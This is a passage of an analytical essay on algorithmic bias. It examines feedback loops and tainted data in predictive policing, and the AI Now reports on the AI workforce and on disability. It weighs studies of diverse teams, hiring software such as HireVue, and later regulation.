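Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop because they come from both districts, wherever the officer is. If reports and police discoveries count equally, the formula in Ensign and colleagues gives the 11 percent district about 53.6 percent of patrols, when its true share of crime is 52.4 percent. The remaining error is small in this example, but it grows as the gap in crime rates widens or as the system relies more on what officers find. Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol's algorithm with data from Oakland, California, and still found a feedback problem after including residents' reports. But the simulation concerned drug crime, which PredPol said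 it left out of its forecasts, so the simulation tests the algorithm more than the product as sold.

Ensign and colleagues also offer a correction. If officers spend 90 percent of their time in a district, the software should discard 90 percent of the crimes they discover there. This works in the model, where officers find crime and residents report it at its true rate. They acknowledge that real reporting is uneven and that the correction might then fail. It also would not correct for planted evidence, because it adjusts only for where officers spend their time.

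Richardson and colleagues describe a broader feedback loop that includes the public. In this loop, heavy policing of a neighborhood makes its residents look dangerous, other people call the police about harmless behavior, and the calls become data. They cite a New York study which found that complaints to the city's 311 line rose faster in poorer communities of color that had the largest influx of white residents. The loop is plausible, but no one has measured all of it, from forecast to prejudice to call and back to forecast.

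### Available is not the same as used

Showing that tainted records changed a system's forecasts would require running the software with and without those records and comparing the results, but vendors and police did not give the necessary access. We also can't estimate how common the problem is from the thirteen places, because Richardson and colleagues chose them for their misconduct. The researchers did not look at forecasting systems in forces with clean records, at least partly because few forces have been investigated so thoroughly.

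Still, secrecy should count against the police and the vendors, not against the critics. A company that had removed the years of unlawful policing from its data could have said so, and "Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" found little or no sign that any had tried. The paper argues that public agencies should have to examine such systems independently, and cites algorithmic impact assessments as one way to do it.

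In 2018, before the article appeared, Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist who co-founded PredPol, argued that researchers should learn to detect and correct bias in police data "rather than rejecting such data out of hand". Richardson and colleagues cite him and disagree. They argue that if a police force falsifies some records, no one can reliably tell which of its other records are sound.

Brantingham also had evidence from a field experiment in Los Angeles, where police patrolled areas chosen by an algorithm on some days and by human analysts on others. Patrols based on the algorithm cut crime by an average of 7.4 percent, while those based on the analysts' choices had no significant effect. Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler later found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the two conditions. This is useful evidence that the software did not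 make arrests more skewed than existing practice, but it cannot show that either was fair, because the analysts also worked from police data. Saunders and colleagues note that developers of the software co-wrote the study reporting the fall in crime, and that a separate trial elsewhere found no reduction in property crime.

PredPol's main defense was that officers' prejudices do not affect the victim reports it relied on. Richardson and colleagues replied that officers still decide whether a call becomes a recorded crime, and that people who distrust the police call less often. Later research supports the second point. In 2021 Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova simulated a forecasting system for Bogotá, Colombia, using survey data on how often victims in each district report crimes. Even when it used only victim reports, the system overlooked some high-crime districts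 where few people reported crimes. Victims there would get too little policing, a harm that gets less attention than overpolicing.

Chicago police data provide the best evidence against the article's more sweeping statements. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, trained a model to predict who would be shot within 18 months. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, almost 13 percent were shot during that period. The predictions did not, on average, exaggerate the risk to Black men, although Black male victims were more likely to have had enough contact with the police for the model to make a prediction.

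Biased records do not always produce biased forecasts, and a great deal seems to depend on what the system forecasts. A gunshot wound usually comes to official notice whatever an officer thinks of the victim, while a drug arrest happens only if an officer decides to make it. The article's argument is therefore strongest for systems that predict arrests or crimes that police discover themselves, and weaker for those that predict shootings. Heller and colleagues had social services in mind, and even a good forecast of who is in danger does not justify treating that person as a suspect.

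### Cancellations and bans

Chicago ended its program on November 1, 2019, six months after the article came out. The inspector general's advisory found that the scores had not been updated for nearly two and a half years, that staff lacked proper training, and that any officer could look the scores up. It also found that the models treated an arrest as proof of a crime even when no conviction followed, which is close to the article's criticism. But the advisory does not mention the article, and its file number suggests that the review began in 2018, before the article was published. The program also ended because federal funding was running out and the department had never obtained the algorithm from the university that built it. The ACLU of Illinois welcomed the decision, citing years of public criticism and a study, apparently RAND's, showing that the databases were ineffective.

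In April 2019 the Los Angeles police dropped a program that scored individuals. A year later they stopped using PredPol, and the police chief cited its cost during the pandemic. The department's inspector general had criticized its data programs in March 2019. Richardson and colleagues posted their draft online a week before news of that review, too late to have prompted it, and their final version cites the news coverage.

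In June 2020 Santa Cruz, California, one of PredPol's first customers, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. New Orleans and Oakland followed within about a year. These bans came after the murder of George Floyd and long local campaigns against police surveillance. Unless a council's records cite the study, the bans can't be attributed to it.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, so it would not have applied to PredPol. It also does not depend on how police obtained their data. A separate part of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems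 to examine their training data for bias, which is closer to what Richardson and colleagues wanted.

In Britain, by contrast, the government announced plans in August 2025 for a real-time map, due by 2030, to predict where crime will happen. Amnesty International had reported that February that almost three-quarters of UK police forces had used some form of crime prediction, mostly about places, and had called for a ban. The United States has no federal ban. PredPol, renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, but police can still buy forecasting software from other companies.

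The most specific recommendation in "Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" was that future police reform agreements should restrict the use of data from periods of unlawful policing. None of the agreements reviewed in the paper did so, and no later consent decree is known to contain such a restriction. Chicago's inspector general recommended deleting the old risk scores from police databases, but that would not remove the arrest records used to calculate them.

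A court would find it hard to write a restriction on the use of tainted police records. "Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" argues that no one can separate them from sound ones. If that is right, the court would have to exclude everything from the affected years, including genuine reports of burglaries and shootings. A narrower clause could exclude only stops and arrests that officers chose to make, and still allow victims' reports. Opportunities to try either approach are shrinking. In November 2018 the Justice Department made consent decrees harder to obtain, and in May 2025 it moved to abandon proposed decrees in Minneapolis and Louisville and closed investigations of several other forces. Fewer investigations also mean fewer official findings like those that made this study possible.

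## Where does AI bias come from, according to the reports on the AI workforce and on disability?

Both reports trace bias to the institutions that build and use AI, and to their ideas of what a normal person is. They conclude that engineers can't remove bias by correcting data and code alone. Later research supports part of this, but suggests that the data matters more than who writes the code, and that technical fixes achieve more than either report says they can.

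### The workforce argument and the Amazon tool

West and colleagues argue that discrimination in the AI workforce and bias in AI products are two versions of one problem, so companies cannot solve one without solving the other. A small, mostly white and male group decides what to build and for whom, and the resulting systems disadvantage the same people the industry excludes. West and colleagues call this a feedback loop, though a looser one than in policing.

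Their main example is an experimental Amazon program for ranking job applicants, which Reuters revealed in 2018. Amazon had trained it on the company's past hiring, and it marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" or came from graduates of all-women's colleges. Engineers adjusted the program to treat these terms neutrally but could not guarantee that it would be unbiased, and Amazon abandoned it. The company said its recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates.

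The makeup of Amazon's workforce affected this product, because the record of past hiring led the software to favor men. But the case doesn't show that a more diverse team of programmers would have built a fairer tool, since they would have worked from the same record.

A technical correction can also do harm. Uber's facial recognition system locked out some drivers who were undergoing gender transition. One attempt to make such software more accurate used videos of transgender YouTubers without their consent. West and colleagues suggest that verifying accounts another way may be a better fix than gathering more data. They think some systems, such as those that claim to detect sexual orientation from a face, should not exist.

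### How many women work in AI?

The report's best-known figure comes from Element AI, a Canadian company, which found that women were 18 percent of the authors at 21 leading AI conferences. Wired looked at company websites and found that women made up 15 percent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 percent at Google. Websites can be out of date, and these counts leave out most of the engineers who turn research into products. Black employees made up 2.5 percent of the workforce at Google and 4 percent at Facebook and at Microsoft. Those figures cover each whole company, so they are weak evidence about AI teams.

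West and colleagues distrusted the World Economic Forum's higher estimate of 22 percent because the Forum had counted LinkedIn users who listed AI skills and guessed their gender from their first names. The same objection may apply to the 18 percent figure, since counts of thousands of authors usually rely on similar guesses. WomenTech Network, an organization for women in technology, has collected the recent data, and the objection certainly applies to much of it.

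| Women's share | Group counted | Year of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | AI research staff on Google's website | 2018 |
| 15% | AI research staff on Facebook's website | 2018 |
| 18% | Authors at 21 AI conferences | 2018 |
| 22% | AI professionals on LinkedIn, worldwide | 2018 |
| 30.5% | AI professionals on LinkedIn, worldwide | 2024 |
| 34.3% | AI professionals on LinkedIn, United States | 2025 |
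| 26% | New hires into AI jobs, United States | 2025 |

Women's share of AI professionals on LinkedIn worldwide has risen, although changes in how LinkedIn identifies these professionals could explain some of the increase. But women were half of new hires outside AI in 2025, and only about a quarter of new hires in AI. If that continues, their share of the American AI workforce will probably fall. None of the later figures updates the counts at Google and Facebook.

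### The pipeline explanation

Companies often blame low representation on the "pipeline", the supply of qualified women and people of color from schools and universities. In 2016 Facebook's chief diversity officer wrote that representation would depend on more people getting the necessary skills through public education. West and colleagues reply that 91 large Silicon Valley companies did better than Facebook that year at hiring Black, Latino and multiracial employees. The comparison would be more convincing if it covered only engineers.

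*Discriminating Systems* has better evidence about what happens once women are qualified. Almost half of the women who go into technology eventually leave, more than double the percentage of men. At recruiting sessions that companies held at one West Coast university, the presenters were mostly men, and the few female engineers either rarely spoke or talked only about company culture. Companies that blame the pipeline have also spent little on it. In 2017, 32 leading technology firms gave $500 million to charitable causes, of which $335,000 went to programs for women and girls of color.

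The report is too dismissive of the pipeline, however. Carnegie Mellon University stopped requiring programming experience for admission to computer science and looked for leadership experience instead. This change to the pipeline sharply increased the enrollment of women, with no drop in grades or test scores.

Eight of the report's 12 recommendations concern workplaces. Companies should publish pay by race and gender, close pay gaps (including for contract workers), report harassment claims, recruit beyond elite universities, and explain how they set starting levels and promotions. They should also put more people from underrepresented groups in senior posts and tie executives' rewards to hiring and retention. Universities should diversify AI departments and conference committees. The other four recommendations are to disclose publicly where AI systems are in use, test systems before and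 after release, include more disciplines in research, and decide whether a system should be built at all.

### Do diverse teams build fairer systems?

The best test of the causal claim is a field experiment, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020). About 400 machine learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's math scores from the kind of information in a job application. One group got data from a representative sample of people, and three groups got data from a skewed sample. Of those three, one also got a reminder about bias, and another got both the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting it. The researchers then compared the predictions for 20,000 people with their real scores, and tested whether changing only a person's gender changed the prediction.

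Skewed data caused most of the bias. The researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code, and engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias did no better. The evidence is weaker for race than for gender, because only about 5 percent of the engineers, or roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino. The reminder made predictions more accurate mainly by reducing their variance, and had little effect on bias. The guide reduced bias for engineers who understood and followed it, but most did not.

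A mixed team could still have an advantage. Programs written by two men tended to make the same mistakes, while those written by a man and a woman made different ones, so averaging the mixed pair's predictions worked better. If the errors of two programs have equal variance *v* and correlation *r*, the variance of their average is *v*(1 + *r*)/2. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging removes only a tenth of the variance, but with 0.2 it removes four-tenths. Averaging cannot remove a bias that both programs share, so if both underrate women by five points, the average will also be five points too low.

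The experiment counts against the idea that hiring more women will by itself produce fairer code. It does not test the institutional part of the argument, because the researchers had already chosen the task and the data, which a company's managers would choose in real life.

Newer studies are more favorable to diverse teams but provide weaker evidence. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, asked 27 pairs of students to rank possible features of a bank's lending software, including eight that promoted fairness and eight that threatened it. Pairs with at least one LGBTQ member made an average of 6.92 clearly fair choices out of 16, against 6.50 for the other pairs. The pairs with an LGBTQ member rejected more of the harmful features but gave top priority to fewer of the helpful ones. These results are too weak to support the paper's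 title, because the sample was too small for significance tests and the researchers chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation only after seeing that it gave groups of similar size.

Practitioners tend to believe that team diversity helps. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) draws on 25 interviews at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. Interviewees said that diverse teams are better at spotting bias, but the study did not measure the systems those teams built. Practitioners interviewed for *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) also named homogeneous teams as a warning sign, and stressed that diversity means more than demographics.

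That last point is close to an argument West and colleagues reject. Advocates of "cognitive diversity" want different ways of thinking to count alongside race and gender, or instead of them. James Damore, then a Google engineer, went further in a 2017 memo, calling policies aimed at equal representation "unfair, divisive, and bad for business" and arguing that biological differences partly explain why fewer women work in technology. The fairness objection has some merit, since American law generally forbids employers to prefer an applicant because of race or sex.

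The report responds to Damore mostly with the history of biological determinism, which does not settle whether he was right. Its own figures are stronger evidence against his view. Women's share of computer science majors in the United States fell from 37 percent in 1984 to 18 percent in 2015, and women are half of computer science students in Malaysia. Biology cannot explain such a fast fall or such a large difference between countries, even if it plays some smaller part.

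### Disability and the idea of normal

The disability workshop had 30 listed participants, including disability scholars, computer scientists and employees of Microsoft and IBM. It opened with the distinction in disability studies between the medical model and the social model. In the medical model, disability is an impairment within a person, which doctors or engineers should try to fix. In the social model, it is the product of environments and attitudes. If a deaf applicant fails a telephone interview, the problem is the applicant's hearing under the medical model and the employer's choice of a telephone under the social model. Whittaker and colleagues lean toward the social model, but they acknowledge that strict versions of it neglect real difficulties such as chronic pain.

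The disability report applies the distinction to products that promise to make disabled people more like everyone else, such as software that coaches autistic people to make eye contact. It also uses the term "assistive pretext", from co-author Mara Mills, a historian of technology, for technology that developers justify by its benefits to disabled people and then redirect to a larger market. AT&T, for example, promoted its work with deaf people without being committed to serving them. Automatic lip-reading may follow the same path, since a tool for deaf people can also be used for surveillance. The concept is useful but easy to overextend. The report's "classic example" is the sloped curb, but wheelchair users still have sloped curbs even though parents with strollers like them too.

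### Why disability strains fairness tests

A standard fairness test divides people into groups, such as men and women, and compares a system's error rates for each group. Disability is harder to divide this way because it includes blindness, depression, asthma and many rare conditions, some of which are invisible or come and go within a day. A system could work well for disabled people on average and still fail everyone with a particular speech disorder.

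Such failures are hard to see when the affected group is small. If one person in 1,000 has a certain condition and a company tests its software on 10,000 people, about ten will have the condition. If the software fails for five of those ten and for nobody else, its overall accuracy is still 99.95 percent.

The report describes a test by Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian design researcher. She showed models for self-driving cars footage of a friend who moves her wheelchair backward with her feet, and all of them would have run her over. Later, "smarter" models made the same error with greater confidence, presumably because they had been trained on more examples of wheelchairs moving the usual way. Whittaker and colleagues conclude that no amount of additional data can solve this problem, but that is too strong. Although more data of the same kind may make an unusual person look even more unusual,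 developers can also seek out the missing cases. The Speech Accessibility Project, which the University of Illinois runs with large technology companies, has found that speech recognition improves considerably after training on recordings of people with Parkinson's disease.

The harder objection is about privacy, because collecting such data or testing a system for bias requires knowing who is disabled, and disclosing a disability can harm people. One workshop participant had been refused life insurance because of an anxiety disorder. The poet Jillian Weise, whose prosthetic leg transmits data, worried that her insurer might decide she had not walked enough to deserve the next one. Companies sometimes avoid asking by having online workers label people as disabled, largely by guessing. Software can also infer a condition without consent, and researchers have proposed diagnosing Parkinson's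 disease from how a person moves a computer mouse.

### Hiring software

The report illustrates these problems with HireVue, a company that sold software to score video interviews. Its system compared applicants' speech and facial movements with those of employees whom a firm had already rewarded. A stroke survivor or a blind applicant might therefore score badly for reasons unrelated to the job. HireVue also sought a patent for detecting disability in videos so that it could adjust the scores. The stated purpose was to reduce discrimination, but an employer could use the same information to reject applicants.

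Later tests confirm that more general AI models can disadvantage disabled applicants. In 2025 Mahika Phutane, Hayoung Jung and colleagues examined 2,820 hiring scenarios generated by six language models, in which the candidates varied by disability, gender, nationality and caste. They scored the text for eight kinds of harm, such as treating a candidate as a token or as an inspiration for merely doing a job. Text about disabled candidates contained significantly more of these harms, and many leading models failed to classify them as harmful. The study measured how models write about candidates, so it does not show how many people would miss out on jobs.

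In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Kate Glazko and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rank two versions of a résumé, one of which had extra awards and activities related to disability. These additions made the résumé stronger, but GPT-4 ranked it first only about a quarter of the time. With written instructions to avoid ableism, GPT-4 ranked it first in 37 of 60 trials. The instructions reduced the bias substantially but left a good deal of it in place, and they helped much less for some disabilities than for others.

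People who favor better data and testing also have the practical argument that the alternative to flawed software is often a flawed human. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, had business decision-makers read different arguments about bias and then asked them whether to adopt AI. Those who read that algorithmic bias was inescapable tended to choose human review, even when the AI reduced racial and gender disparities and engineers could improve it further. Arguments that compared the AI with existing practice had the opposite effect. Both AI Now reports would be more useful to an employer if they made that comparison more often.

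Whittaker and colleagues offer questions and general aims more than a specific plan. They want disabled people to set priorities from the start, and they ask how people could contest an automated diagnosis or opt out beforehand. They also suggest that disabled workers could ally with Amazon warehouse staff, whose automated work targets cause chronic injuries. They don't explain how a small company should recruit disabled testers or what it should do when different groups' needs conflict.

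### What happened next

Whittaker testified before the House science committee about AI's social and ethical implications on June 26, 2019, two months after the workforce report was published. Like AI Now's comments to Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, the testimony is not by itself evidence of influence.

Companies changed what they published about their workforces for reasons other than the 2019 report. Apple, Facebook and Google first published diversity figures in 2014, after the engineer Tracy Chou called for them. Microsoft agreed to publish statistics on misconduct complaints after its employees protested in 2019. In January 2025 President Trump issued orders against diversity programs. Meta ended its main programs that month, and Google dropped its hiring targets in February. Google, Meta and Microsoft then stopped publishing their usual annual workforce reports, the source of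 the 2019 report's figures on Black employees.

HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analyzing applicants' faces. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, had complained to the FTC about the company in November 2019, the same month the disability report came out. The complaint is a more likely cause of the change than the report. The EU's AI Act has since banned most software that infers emotions at work.

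Gerard Quinn, then the UN special rapporteur on disability rights, presented a report on AI to the Human Rights Council in March 2022. He also warned about hiring software and urged governments and companies to consult disabled people. The UN's disability convention already required governments to consult them long before the workshop, so the shared recommendation is weak evidence that the workshop influenced his report.

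The closest American measure was guidance issued in May 2022 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law. The guidance explained how the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to hiring algorithms. Under it, employers might have to offer another form of assessment, and could be liable if a vendor's software screened out a disabled person able to do the job. One example was interview software that analyzes speech patterns and gives a low score to someone with a speech impediment. This closely resembles the HireVue discussion, but no known document links the two. The EEOC removed the guidance from its website in January 2025.

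The removal did not change the law, and rejected applicants can still sue. But Whittaker and colleagues point out that proving a pattern of discrimination requires results for many candidates. The employer has those results but little reason to share them, and an applicant may not even know that software scored the interview.
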